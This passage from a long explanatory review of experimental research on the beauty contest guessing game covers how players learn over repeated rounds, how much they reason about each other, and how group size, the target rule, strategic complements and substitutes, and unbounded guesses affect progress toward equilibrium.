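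To test learning direction theory, Stahl had to specify how much players adjust, so he assumed that each player's factor moves part of the way toward the factor that would have been best in the previous round. He then simulated 1,000 data sets in which players learned this way. His own model's lead over the theory never reached a third of its lead on Nagel's data. This test is much stricter than counting changes in the right direction, but it rejects only Stahl's version of the theory. Because each student made only four guesses, he also had to assume that everyone learns at the same speed.

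*Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games* reports a later experiment that gave players more time, with two runs of 15 rounds in which they chose among five options. The results again supported rule learning and counted against the idea that people simply give a best reply to the last round. The games were not beauty contests, so the results support the general idea of rule learning more than the particular steps.

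### Players who expect the others to learn

In Ho, Camerer and Weigelt's 1998 experiments, each player made 20 guesses instead of four. The 277 players formed 27 groups of three and 28 groups of seven. Every group played two ten-round games, one with a multiplier below 1 and one with a multiplier above 1.

In the learning model, players at the lowest level guess around a weighted average of earlier targets rather than at random. Players one level up expect everybody else to do this and choose the best reply, as in the level-k model.

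In a group of seven with p = 0.7 and a last target of 20, a player who follows only the latest target guesses 20. A player who expects the other six to guess 20 should guess 13.3, after allowing for the effect of their own guess on the average. Ho and his coauthors estimated that about 70 percent of players reason the second way. They also tested simpler learning rules, including learning direction theory, and rejected them. Duffy and Nagel suspect that learning direction theory failed there for the same reason as in their own longer games. In a group of three, one odd guess has a large effect on the target, which makes the last round a poor guide to the next.

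The 70 percent agrees well with Nagel's results, although the labels are different. The last target is p times the last average, so a player who copies it is taking one step in Nagel's terms, and a player who responds to players who do this is taking about two. So in both studies, the most common type of player expects the others to adjust to the last result and tries to stay one step ahead. The match isn't exact, because players in the model may also give weight to older targets, which are higher when guesses have been falling.

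Adding players who look ahead also improved later models. In *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) took a model in which people learn only from past payoffs and added some sophisticated players, who understand that others are learning and respond to what they expect them to do next. They found that the mixed model described and predicted behavior in beauty contests and repeated trust games better than the purely adaptive one.

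In these accounts, guesses can fall because the reference point falls or because players change how far they reason from it. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* (Ho, Park and Su, 2021) presents a model that allows for both. Its level-0 players adjust to past results, and its higher-level players revise their beliefs about the others' levels and change their own level accordingly. Both kinds of learning were statistically significant in data from beauty contests.

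### Does reasoning get deeper with practice?

Nagel found no support for increasing depth of reasoning in data from 115 students, because two steps remained the most common choice throughout. Stahl read the same data as strong support for it, because players who started with zero or one step moved up to two, and in three of the seven sessions they began to move up to three.

Stahl and Nagel disagree partly about where the students started. Stahl estimated that 42 percent of them initially favored zero steps. In his model, these students' first guesses have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 26, so they can be almost anything. Nagel's category for zero steps covered only guesses at or just below 50. A later concentration around two steps looks like a large improvement if nearly half the students started at zero, but a much smaller one if most were already at one or two.

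They also measured different things. The most common number of steps can stay at two while the rest of the group moves up, as happened in Nagel's data for p = 2/3. Between rounds 2 and 4, the share of students who guessed around or above the last average fell from 28 to 9 percent. The share who took three or more steps was 19 percent in rounds 2 and 3 and 33 percent in round 4. With p = 1/2, the share who took three or more steps fell from 29 percent in round 2 to 17 percent in round 3, then rose to 44 percent in round 4, above the 29 percent who took exactly two steps.

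Another of Nagel's tests points to a change in round 4, when guesses were significantly lower than one step from the previous round's average in six of the seven sessions. They were not significantly lower in rounds 2 and 3. So her conclusion holds for the most common choice, but it understates how far the students as a whole had moved by the end.

Steps become hard to measure when the numbers are small. In round 4 with p = 1/2, the category for three steps was only about 0.3 wide. A student who wrote 0.5 just because it was small could fall into that category without calculating anything. Stahl thought that players' rounding would hide the differences between steps after the fourth round, and suggested letting players choose from 0 to 10,000 in longer experiments.

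His model predicts that players' depth of reasoning keeps rising if the game goes on. When most players take two steps, taking three wins, and once enough players have learned this, taking four wins. Each increase can happen only after the one before it, so four rounds are too few to test the prediction.

Duffy and Nagel's ten-round sessions come closer to a real test. Over the first four rounds, they found no significant increase in depth of reasoning in any of their three games. Over ten rounds, players did seem to reason more deeply later on in the game that used the median, most clearly in the last four rounds, but Duffy and Nagel found no such increase in the games that used the average or the highest guess. Their explanation is that a single guess of 100 barely affects the median, so players can follow their reasoning further without worrying that someone will spoil the result.

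This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single group of students, and the measurement problem is worse in late rounds. With p = 1/2, lowering a guess from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as more than three steps of reasoning, even though a player can do it by adding one zero after the decimal point.

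## Do players need to see the results for their guesses to fall?

Guesses can fall even when players see no results, but they don't always. In one experiment with larger groups, guesses fell over ten rounds although players saw no results until the end. In another, with pairs, most players reached zero when they saw each other's numbers, but guesses showed no downward trend when players saw nothing.

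After each round, Nagel wrote all the guesses on the blackboard. Her students saw what the others had chosen, found out whether they had won, and had another chance to think about the same problem. Any of these could lower a guess, and experimenters can separate their effects by holding back some or all of the results.

### Ten rounds in the dark

Weber (2003), in *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, had people play the game ten times and gave them no feedback until all ten rounds were over. Their first guesses were similar to those in other experiments. By the tenth round, the average guess had fallen significantly.

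Most explanations of why guesses fall in repeated games don't work when players never see the results. Players can't correct their last mistake if they don't know whether they guessed too high or too low, and they can't use the last average as a reference point if they don't know what it was. But they can still imagine an average. Someone who guessed 33 in the first round may realize that the others are also getting a second chance, expect them to average 33 this time, and guess 22.

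*Estimating depth of reasoning in a repeated guessing game with no feedback* (Runco, 2012) estimates each player's level in every round of Weber's experiment. From one round to the next, most players stayed at the same level or moved up by one or two. Players at levels 0 and 1 were more likely to move up than players at levels 2 and 3. In some versions of the analysis, players at the highest levels had a fairly large chance of dropping back. Runco concludes that people quickly become more sophisticated just by repeating the task.

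Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody learned anything. If people's levels changed at random, players at level 0 could only move up and players at the top level could only move down. But random changes would not make the average guess drop over ten rounds. Being asked the same question ten times may make people think they ought to change their answer, but that doesn't explain why their answers moved toward the equilibrium.

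### Pairs who saw everything, a little or nothing

Grosskopf and Nagel held back information in a two-player game with p = 2/3, in which zero is the best choice whatever the other player does. Their players were first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory, and each played ten rounds with the same unknown partner.

With full information, students learned their partner's choice, two thirds of the average, and how much they had won after each round. With partial information, they learned only how much they had won. With no information, they knew that the experimenters had worked out the winner, but didn't learn the result until the end of the session.

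| | Full information | Partial information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 34 | 46 | 52 |
| Chose zero in round 10 | 73.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Pairs with a significant downward trend | 13 of 17 | 5 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| Losers who guessed lower in the next round | 75% | 54% | 50% |
| Winners above zero who guessed lower in the next round | 66% | 35% | 42% |

Even with full information, the median guess took seven rounds to reach zero. With partial information, guesses drifted down slowly. With no information, they showed no overall trend, and in one of the 26 pairs they rose significantly.

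Telling players that they had lost made almost no difference to whether they guessed lower in the next round. Half of the losers in the no-information group guessed lower without knowing they had lost, compared with 54 percent of the losers who knew. Another 39 percent of those who knew guessed higher. With two players, the lower number always wins, so the loser should always guess lower. But a player who hasn't worked this out can't tell from a loss alone which way to move.

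Winning could even mislead a player. One player with partial information won round 9 with a guess of 8. The player chose 8 again in round 10, explaining that it had worked the last time, but lost to the partner, who chose 5.

A player who sees both guesses and the target may notice after a few rounds that the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 40 and 10, the target is 16.7, and the player who guessed 40 can see that 10 was closer. One student wrote in round 7 that "it is always the lower number that wins" and that zero was the lowest possible number. In round 10, this student's partner wrote that the other player had always won with zero, so it seemed worth trying zero too.

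The 73.5 percent who chose zero in the last round therefore include people who had understood the game and people who were copying. Grosskopf and Nagel could partly tell them apart by what they did after first losing to a partner. Six players went straight to zero after losing to a number above zero, and all six stayed there for the rest of the game. Another eight switched to zero after losing to a partner who had chosen it. Five of them also stayed at zero, but the other three kept moving their guesses up and down.

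A few players may have found zero without any information. Leaving ties aside, players in the no-information group switched from a positive number to zero 20 times and from zero to a positive number 14 times. This implies that about 7 of the 52 chose zero in the first round, compared with 13 in the last. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that thinking again helps some people while others change their guesses aimlessly.

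### Why do the two experiments disagree?

Grosskopf and Nagel note that their no-information result differs from Weber's, but they don't explain why. The most obvious difference is the number of players, but it is hard to see why people in pairs would gain less from thinking. Players in a pair don't have to predict anyone else's guess, and those who reason in steps from 50 can move from 33 to 22 as easily as players in a large group.

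The Barcelona students also provide a rough test of whether the number of players is the whole explanation. After the ten rounds in pairs, everyone in a session played four more rounds as a single group. If the number of players were the whole explanation, guesses should have fallen in the no-information groups, which had 16 or 18 members and still saw no results. They didn't fall significantly there either. But there were only four rounds, and these students had already made ten guesses in a very similar game. Even the students with full information showed no significant fall in this part of the experiment, which is unusual for a larger group, so it may have been a poor setting in which to look for one.

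The procedure doesn't easily explain this either. Grosskopf and Nagel asked students to write down a reason for every choice. According to Rick and Weber (2010), in *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback*, making players explain their choices has much the same effect as withholding the results, probably because both encourage deeper thinking. If so, having to give reasons should have made the Barcelona students more likely to rethink their guesses, and the guesses more likely to fall.

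Low stakes may have mattered. In each pair, the winner of a round got 100 pesetas (about 64 cents) or, in later sessions, 1 euro, which is a small incentive to work through the same problem ten times. The students with full information played for the same prizes and mostly reached zero, but they could learn from their partner's numbers with little effort, while students who saw nothing had to work out the answer themselves.

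The two experiments may also have drawn different mixes of people. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, the naive students' guesses averaged close to 50 throughout three minutes of thinking. A sample with more people like them could easily show no overall fall.

Later work gives Weber's finding some support. In three experiments, Rick and Weber found that people learned to use iterated dominance without feedback. But this is not independent confirmation, because Rick and Weber's paper shares an author with the original and Runco reanalyzed the original data instead of collecting new guesses. To settle whether group size matters, an experimenter would have to assign people at random to pairs or larger groups, give both the same instructions and prizes, and show no one the results.

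The evidence so far suggests that some people lower their guesses when given another chance to think, and that many more do so when they see other people's numbers. Telling players only whether they won or lost has little effect, at least when they play in pairs.

### What players take to a new game

Players who reach zero after ten rounds may have understood why the guesses fell, or they may only have followed the trend. Having them play a new game can help show which. Rick and Weber draw on a distinction from psychology between shallow learning, which helps people only with the current task, and deeper learning, which they can apply to other situations.

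In the experiments by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, each group played two games, one with a multiplier below 1 and the other with one above 1. Experience with the first game hardly changed players' first guesses in the second, but their later guesses approached the equilibrium faster than those of players without experience.

If these players had fully understood the first game, they should have started the second much closer to its equilibrium. They had little reason to worry about inexperienced opponents, because everyone in the group had just played the same ten rounds. The players seem to have learned that the average keeps moving in one direction and that they need to stay ahead of it. They hadn't simply learned to guess lower or higher, since the equilibrium in the second game was at the opposite end of the range. What they learned helps only after a round or two, when they can see where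 the average is.

Grosskopf and Nagel found a similar pattern when students with full information played the larger game first. These students started too high in the two-player game, but their median guess reached zero by the fifth round, sooner than in pairs without experience.

In Rick and Weber's experiments, people who had learned iterated dominance without feedback could apply it to new games with a similar structure, while people who had played the first games with feedback usually could not. Feedback makes guesses fall faster in the beauty contest, but it also lets a player do well by guessing somewhat below the last average, without having to understand why the average is falling. Without feedback, a player can only make progress by thinking about the game itself.

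The results of Ho and his coauthors are consistent with this. Their players saw the results and learned something useful about how groups move, but not enough to choose well at the start of a new game. Georganas and colleagues found that a player's level of reasoning in one family of games did not predict their level in another, so we can't assume that people carry a fixed level with them either.

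### Experienced players among newcomers

In two experiments published in 2005, Robert Slonim had experienced players compete against newcomers in games similar to the beauty contest. First-time players behaved the same whether or not their opponents were experienced, but after some play they quickly learned to take their opponents' experience into account. Whenever new players joined, guesses stopped moving toward the equilibrium. Experienced players also earned more than less experienced ones, a result that *Experience Pays* cites as evidence for the value of experience in markets.

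Suppose that newcomers average 37, as Nagel's students did in their first round with p = 2/3, and that experienced players predict everyone correctly and guess the target exactly. If s is the share of newcomers, the group's average A must satisfy

A = 37 × s + (1 − s) × 2/3 × A,

which gives A = 111 × s / (1 + 2 × s).

| Share of newcomers | Average guess | Target, and guess of experienced players |
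|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| 50% | 27.8 | 18.5 |

When only a quarter of the players are new, the average guess is half of what it would be in a group of newcomers. The experienced players expect the newcomers to guess high, so they raise their own guesses, which raises the average further. Economists call such choices strategic complements, because a player's best guess rises when others guess higher. Liu (2016), in *Heterogeneity in Guessing Games*, studied this disproportionate effect by telling some players the theoretical solution and varying the number of informed players in the group.

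If guesses stop falling when newcomers join, the experienced players haven't necessarily forgotten what they learned. In a group where half the players are new, someone who has worked out the equilibrium and guesses zero will usually lose to someone who guesses 18. Slonim's experienced players earned more because they had learned how other people play, which they could have done without finding the equilibrium.

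The newcomers' behavior is better evidence that players lacked insight. A first-time player who understood how guesses unravel from round to round would expect lower guesses from experienced players, and would guess lower against them. Slonim's newcomers did not do this until they had played some rounds themselves.

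## How do group size and the rules change the path to equilibrium?

Players reach the equilibrium sooner in groups of seven than in groups of three, and sooner when the multiplier is far from 1. One very high guess can slow a group's move toward zero, so guesses fall faster when the target depends on the median than when it depends on the average or the highest guess. First guesses are much closer to zero when there is no upper or lower limit. In groups of five or more, they are also closer to equilibrium when the rules give players a reason to guess low if they expect others to guess high.

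### Groups of three and groups of seven

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt compared groups of three and seven players in two kinds of ten-round game. In one, p was 0.7 or 0.9, players guessed from 0 to 100, and the equilibrium was zero. In the other, p was 1.1 or 1.3, players guessed from 100 to 200, and the equilibrium was 200. The table shows how often players chose the equilibrium number.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 7 | All players |
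|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.1 or 1.3, guesses from 100 to 200 | 39.6% | 56.6% | 51.6% |
| p = 0.7 or 0.9, guesses from 0 to 100 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The larger groups did clearly better when p was above 1. When p was below 1, the difference was marginal, and hardly anyone chose zero in groups of either size.

Players' influence on the average would lead us to expect the opposite. Suppose a player with p = 0.7 expects the others to average 50. The guess that exactly hits the target is 30.4 in a group of three and 33.3 in a group of seven, because a low guess pulls the average down further in the smaller group. The same is true of the other multipliers if players expect the others to guess the middle of the range.

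| p | Expected average of the others | Right guess, 3 players | Right guess, 7 players | Ignoring own influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 45 |
| 1.1 | 150 | 173.7 | 167.8 | 165 |
| 1.3 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 195 |

Guessing zero is also safer in a small group. Suppose p = 0.7 and everyone else guesses 20. In a group of three, a player who guesses zero lowers the average to 13.3 and the target to 9.3, and wins. In a group of seven, the average is 17.1 and the target is 12, so zero loses to 20. A guess below 20 wins in that group only if it is above 5. *A Population-centric Approach to the Beauty Contest Game* makes the general point that the number of extra steps a player can safely take depends on the population size and p.

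One possible explanation for the poor results in small groups is that players' influence on the average makes the problem harder. Players in a group of seven can treat the average as set by the others, but in a group of three, a third of it comes from their own guess. Someone who notices this has more to work out before taking even one step of reasoning. But players who don't notice, as Nagel's students apparently didn't, will guess 35 in both groups. The explanation therefore works only if a good number of players notice their influence but can't work out how to account for it.

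Duffy and Nagel suggest a simpler reason, that one player has more influence on the average in a small group. If p = 0.7 and a player's guess jumps from 10 to 100, the target rises by 21 in a group of three but by only 9 in a group of seven. Even without such jumps, the average of three guesses varies about one and a half times as much from round to round as the average of seven. Players in small groups who start from the last average therefore have a less reliable reference point, and may not notice a steady trend in the guesses.

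This fits better with what players do in repeated games, where most rely on the last result. A good test would be to have groups of three and seven play for a fraction of the median instead of the average. If three people guess 10, 12 and 14, and the highest guesser switches to 100, the median is still 12. If small groups were still slower in that game, one player's power to swing the average could not be the main reason.

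The pattern seen with seven players doesn't necessarily extend to thousands, because a huge group doesn't guarantee low first guesses. The thousands of *Politiken* readers guessed nearly as high as Nagel's students. *Financial Times* readers guessed about half as high as the students, but they also had much longer to think and were very different people.

Ebrahimi and colleagues checked how much of the gap between the student and newspaper averages could come from how players see their opponents rather than from how far they reason. They held the average number of thinking steps at 1.12, which fits Nagel's students, and varied only how representative a sample of opponents the players see. This lowered the predicted average from 36.7 to 34.5 at most, just over 2 points of a gap of almost 18.

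### Games that take three steps or eight

When p is above 1 and players may guess zero, the game has a second equilibrium at zero. Ho and his coauthors removed it by setting the lowest guess at 100. Everyone guessing 100 is not an equilibrium, because with p = 1.3 the target is 130 and a player who guesses slightly above 100 wins alone.

When guesses must lie between 100 and 200 and p is greater than 1, players eliminate dominated guesses from the bottom of the range and finish after a few steps. With p = 1.3, the target can't be below 130, so players can rule out everything under 130. If nobody guesses below 130, the target is at least 169. If nobody guesses below 169, it is at least 219.7, which is above the limit, so only 200 remains after three steps. With p = 1.1, the lower bound rises to 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4, 161.1, 177.2 and 194.9, and the eighth step takes it past 200.

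Economists call these games finite because elimination reaches the equilibrium in a finite number of steps, which never happens when p is below 1. Players chose the equilibrium 51.6 percent of the time in the finite games and 4.9 percent of the time in the others.

Players who reason from the middle of the range also reach the equilibrium quickly. Starting from 150 with p = 1.3, one step gives 195 and a second gives 253.5, which is above the limit, so the player chooses 200. With p = 1.1, the first three steps give 165, 181.5 and 199.7, and a fourth goes over the limit. With p = 1.3, the two steps that were most common among Nagel's students are enough to reach the equilibrium.

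Players in a finite game can also win with the equilibrium number long before the whole group chooses it. With p = 1.3, the target is above 200 whenever the average is above 154, so nobody can beat a guess of 200. Players see that 200 wins and can copy it. In the other games, a player who tries zero early usually loses.

The difference between 51.6 and 4.9 percent is therefore a poor measure of how much better players understood the finite games. Someone who guesses 0.5 in the tenth round is very close to equilibrium but doesn't count as choosing it. The two kinds of game also differ in whether p is above or below 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. But it does show that many people can settle on an equilibrium when they can reach it in a few steps and choosing it is rewarded early.

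### How the multiplier changes the speed

Ho and his coauthors also found that groups approached the equilibrium faster when p was further from 1. Much of this difference is arithmetic. If the first average is 50 and everyone then takes one step each round, guessing p times the previous average, the tenth average is 2.0 with p = 0.7 and 19.4 with p = 0.9. If everyone takes two steps, guessing p² times the previous average, the tenth averages are 0.08 and 7.5.

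A multiplier close to 1 also makes the steps of reasoning hard to tell apart. With p = 0.9, one step from 50 is 45 and two steps are 40.5. A few random guesses can easily move the average by more than the gap between these two numbers, so players learn little about whether they should have gone a step further.

An extreme case comes from experiments in which people forecast a share price. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*, describe one in which groups of six predicted the price of an imaginary share for 51 rounds. A computer traded on their predictions and, apart from small random shocks, set the price at

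(average prediction + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 0.05 the interest rate. This works like a beauty contest game with p = 0.95 and a constant added to the target. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60, so that is the equilibrium.

Players of ordinary guessing games typically get close to equilibrium in four or five rounds. In the share price experiment, the players' predictions were very close to each other, but the price stayed well away from 60 for long periods. Among other differences, the forecasters did not know the formula, only that higher predictions would raise the price, and the organizers paid each of them for accuracy instead of giving one prize to the winner. Sonnemans and Tuinstra ran new versions to find out which difference mattered, and concluded that the strength of the feedback, p, was essential.

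With p = 0.95, the price lands close to any prediction that all players share, even one far from the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is 60 and all six players predict 80, the price is 79.05, so they miss by less than 1. Because the payment falls with the square of the error, they lose about 2 percent of the maximum. With p = 2/3, the same predictions would give a price of 73.3, so the players would miss by 6.7 and lose about 90 percent of the maximum.

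Players with p = 0.95 have little reason to change their predictions, while players with p = 2/3 have to change them at once. Even if everyone simply predicted the last price, the distance from equilibrium would take about 14 rounds to halve with p = 0.95, but less than two with p = 2/3.

### Average, median or highest guess

In Duffy and Nagel's games, the target is half the average, half the median or half the highest guess. All three versions have an equilibrium in which everyone guesses zero. Pittsburgh students played each version in three four-round sessions and one ten-round session.

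The versions differ mainly in how much a single extreme guess matters. Suppose five people guess 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and then the person who guessed 25 switches to 100.

| | Target before the switch | Target after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 7.5 | 15 |
| Half the median | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Half the highest guess | 12.5 | 50 |

Duffy and Nagel expected guesses to get closest to zero in the median game, because players there had the least reason to worry about extreme guesses. They expected guesses to stay furthest from zero in the maximum game.

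The results agreed with both predictions. Between the first round and the fourth, the median guess fell by the largest percentage in the median game, followed by the average game and then the maximum game, and both differences were significant. With only four sessions of each version, such a test gives a significant result only if the results of the two versions barely overlap. The order was the same after ten rounds, but that comparison uses only one session per version.

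First-round guesses in the average and median games did not differ significantly. This makes sense if players start from 50, because guesses spread evenly over the range have both an average and a median of 50. Gong, writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, describes an informal game at a Rutgers University statistics party in which 52 people tried to guess half the median. Their guesses ran from 1 to 100, and the median was 25, one step from 50. The winners guessed 12 and 13.

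First guesses were significantly higher in the maximum game than in the other games. Duffy and Nagel think players started from 100 instead of 50 because they had to predict the highest guess. One step of reasoning from 100 gives 50, and two steps give 25. If players did start from 100, they reasoned about as far as players in the other games, and their guesses were higher only because they started from a higher number.

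Players' slower progress in later rounds of the maximum game has a different cause. Whoever makes the highest guess sets the target at half of it, and loses to anyone with a lower positive number. Everyone else has to predict this one person's guess. The target fell steadily in the ten-round median game but had no clear trend from round to round in the ten-round maximum game, so maximum-game players could not get ahead of the others just by following it.

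The choice of 1/2 as the multiplier matters in the maximum game, because zero would not be an equilibrium with a multiplier of 2/3. Suppose everyone is at zero and one player moves up to 10. With a multiplier of 1/2, the target is 5, midway between 0 and 10, so everybody ties and the player gains nothing by moving. With 2/3, the target would be 6.7, and the player at 10 would win alone. Duffy and Nagel note that for multipliers between 1/2 and 1, the maximum game has no equilibrium in which each player settles on one number.

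### Moving the equilibrium away from the edge

In the usual game, the equilibrium is the lowest number anyone can choose. Organizers can move it by adding a constant c to the target, which becomes c + p × the average. The equilibrium is then c / (1 − p), as long as this is within the allowed range. With c = 20 and p = 2/3, it is 60.

Güth, Kocher and Sutter found that groups reached an equilibrium inside the range faster than one at the edge. The researchers had expected this because people tend to avoid extreme choices. Mistakes also partly cancel out when the equilibrium is inside the range, such as at 60, because some are too high and others too low. At an equilibrium of zero, every mistake is too high and pulls the average up.

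Sonnemans and Tuinstra mention Morone and Morone's objection that the result depends partly on the numbers used in the experiment. Morone and Morone agree that first guesses are closer to an equilibrium inside the range, but find that groups may then approach an equilibrium at the edge faster. A group that starts at 50 is only 10 away from an equilibrium of 60 but 50 away from one at zero, so it can finish closer to 60 than it would to zero without moving any faster.

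### When a high guess by others is a reason to guess low

In the games so far, guesses are strategic complements. They are strategic substitutes if a player who expects higher guesses from others should guess lower instead of higher. Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, compared the two with a pair of targets:

complements: 20 + 2/3 × the average of the others' guesses

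substitutes: 100 − 2/3 × the average of the others' guesses

Both games have one equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 60. A player's own guess doesn't count toward their target, so the best reply responds equally strongly to the others' average in both games, but in opposite directions. If their own guess counted, the best reply in a group of three would change by 0.57 points for each one-point change in the others' average with complements, and by 0.36 points with substitutes.

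Suppose that half of a large group naively guesses 30, while the other half, the sophisticated players, correctly predicts the average and guesses the target. With complements, the sophisticated players follow the naive ones, as experienced players do with newcomers, and guess 45, so the average is 37.5. With substitutes, they guess 67.5, which partly offsets the low guesses and raises the average to 48.75. The naive players therefore move the average twice as far from equilibrium with complements as with substitutes.

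Models of limited reasoning make a similar prediction. The next table shows the guesses they imply in a very large group if level-0 players average 50. In the cognitive hierarchy columns, players take an average of two steps of reasoning.

| Level | Level-k, complements | Level-k, substitutes | Cognitive hierarchy, complements | Cognitive hierarchy, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
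| 2 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 63.0 | 55.5 | 59.8 |

In the level-k model, players at each level are equally far from 60 in both games. With substitutes, guesses at successive levels fall on alternate sides of 60, so the group's average is closer to 60 but individual guesses are not. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player with substitutes expects some people to guess too low and others too high, so they choose a number close to 60. Only this model predicts that individual players in a large group will be closer to equilibrium with substitutes.

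Sutan and Willinger had already found such a difference in groups of eight, using almost the same targets. Hanaki and colleagues wanted to know how many players it takes for the difference to appear. They had 1,432 students at a French business school guess once in each game, in groups of 2 to 16 or in groups whose exact size the students did not know. Half the sessions began with complements and half with substitutes, and students did not see the results of the first game before playing the second. The closest guess won 8 euros, but the organizers paid out only one of the two games, chosen at random.

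The middle columns show how far guesses were from 60, on average, in the game that students played first. The last column compares each student's two guesses and shows how much further from 60 the guess with complements was.

| Group size | Complements | Substitutes | Difference for the same student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
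| 6 | 25.3 | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 23.4 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 25.3 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| Unknown | 21.0 | 15.5 | 7.8 |

The paper prints the same complements figures for 6 and 16 players, including the standard deviation, so one set is probably a misprint. The last column comes from a separate calculation.

The difference is statistically significant for groups of five or more and for groups of unknown size, but not for groups of two, three or four. Hanaki and colleagues describe this as larger deviations with complements, but the change at five players comes from the substitutes game, where students in larger groups got much closer to the equilibrium. With complements, students in groups of every size were about 26 away from 60 on average, roughly as far as if they had picked whole numbers at random.

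The results for large groups also favor the cognitive hierarchy model over the strict level-k model, which predicts no difference in individual distances. But unless many students were at level 0, both models predict guesses much closer to 60 than those most students made with complements.

### Why nothing happens with three or four players

With two players, theory predicts no difference between the game with complements and the game with substitutes, because whoever guesses closer to 60 wins in both. If the guesses are 50 and 80 with complements, the player at 50 has a target of 73.3 and misses by 23.3, while the player at 80 has a target of 53.3 and misses by 26.7. With substitutes, their targets are 46.7 and 66.7, so the player at 50 misses by 3.3 and wins again, while the player at 80 misses by 13.3. A guess of 60 is therefore never worse than any other, though this is hard to see from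 the rules.

Hanaki and colleagues expected players in groups of three or more to be further from equilibrium with complements than with substitutes. Their calculations with exact best replies showed one exception, in groups of four, where players at levels 2 and 3 should be slightly further from 60 with substitutes. The exception disappeared under the more realistic assumption that players choose better guesses more often than worse ones but don't always find the best. With that assumption, players are further from equilibrium with complements in every group size from three to seven that the researchers could compute.

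Small samples alone do not explain the lack of a difference in groups of three and four. For groups of four, the 95 percent range for the last column runs from about −0.6 to 4.6, so a small effect is possible, but not one as large as the 7.4 in groups of five. The order of the games mattered in groups of three, where students were 4.6 further from 60 with complements if they played that game first and 2.7 closer if they played it second. The small average effect in these groups may therefore hide some learning between the two games.

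Hanaki and colleagues suggest that people may think differently in very small groups. The students' guesses in these groups were spread fairly evenly over the range, apart from peaks at 50 and 60, whichever game they were playing. Grosskopf and Nagel also found a difference in the ordinary beauty contest game, where people in pairs guessed higher than people in groups of more than three.

Hanaki and colleagues' results bear on why groups of three progressed slowly in the experiments by Ho and his coauthors. In Hanaki and colleagues' games, a player's own guess didn't count, so nobody had to allow for their own influence on the target, and there was no earlier round in which one odd guess could mislead the group. Students with substitutes still did much worse in groups of three or four than in groups of six or eight. Those two explanations for Ho's result therefore don't explain this one very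 well, unless players worry in advance that one strange guess will spoil their calculation.

Hanaki and colleagues propose that the next step is to record people's choices while they think, as Agranov and colleagues did. This could show whether players in small groups reason differently or just give up sooner.

### Complements and substitutes in repeated games

The direction of the feedback can matter even more when a game is repeated. Suppose half the players in a large group repeat the last average and the other half guess the target it implies. The distance from 60 shrinks by a sixth each round with complements and by five sixths with substitutes. It shrinks faster with substitutes because, after a low average, the players who guess the target go above 60 and partly offset those who repeat the average. A group that starts 10 away is 5.8 away after three more rounds with complements, but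 less than 0.1 away with substitutes.

This advantage depends on a mixture of players. If everyone replies to the last average, the average's distance from 60 shrinks by a third each round in both games. The only difference is that with substitutes the average alternates between above and below 60.

Forecasting experiments show a contrast like the one in the mixed group. Hanaki and colleagues report that prices reached equilibrium very quickly when high predictions lowered the price, but often failed to settle and swung widely, much like bubbles and crashes, when high predictions raised it. In a price-setting experiment by Fehr and Tyran, groups of four also adjusted to a new equilibrium much more slowly with complements than with substitutes.

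These experiments used small groups, and economists have doubted whether the results apply to whole markets. Later forecasting experiments used groups of 21 to 32 people and groups of more than 100. With strategic complements, prices still went far from equilibrium, because adding more people doesn't cancel out mistakes that everyone has a reason to follow.

### Guesses without limits

Benhabib and colleagues removed the limits on guesses, so players could choose any number, positive or negative, with up to two decimals. The target was p times the average of the others' guesses. Each player earned 100 points minus the square of their distance from the target, so a player who missed by 5 lost 25 points.

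When players can guess any number, zero is still the only equilibrium for multipliers between −1 and 1, but players can't reach it by eliminating dominated guesses. With p = 2/3, the target has no upper bound, so 300 is the right guess for someone who expects the others to average 450. If first-time players rely on elimination, they should find this version harder.

Students who started with the unlimited game guessed much closer to zero than Nagel's students did. With p = 2/3, their average first guess was 14.03, compared with 36.73 in Nagel's sessions. Fifty-five percent guessed between 0 and 10, while fewer than 10 percent of Nagel's students did. By the same measure of points, players in the unlimited game would earn an average of 56 percent of the maximum, and Nagel's students 35 percent.

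Benhabib and colleagues attribute this to the reference point. A range from 0 to 100 suggests 50 as a starting point, but the natural middle of all positive and negative numbers is zero, and a player who starts at zero stays there after any number of reasoning steps. This agrees with Costa-Gomes and Crawford's evidence that people reason from a midpoint.

The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different students, payment rules and targets. The payment rule probably isn't the reason for the lower guesses, because when Nagel, Bühren and Frank had pairs play the ordinary game for payments based on distance, the guesses had the same distribution as with a single prize. Leaving out a player's own guess makes almost no difference in groups as large as Nagel's. Benhabib and colleagues also dropped guesses above 100 or below -100, which made up 1.4 percent of all choices in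 their experiment. A few guesses in the hundreds could have raised the average noticeably, but they wouldn't change the finding that more than half the students guessed between 0 and 10.

Not all the students chose zero. With p = 2/3, no one chose a negative number, and with positive multipliers the median guess rose with p, as expected if many players had a positive average in mind. With negative multipliers, which make guesses strategic substitutes, about 45 percent of guesses were positive. High and low guesses largely canceled out, so the average was close to zero.

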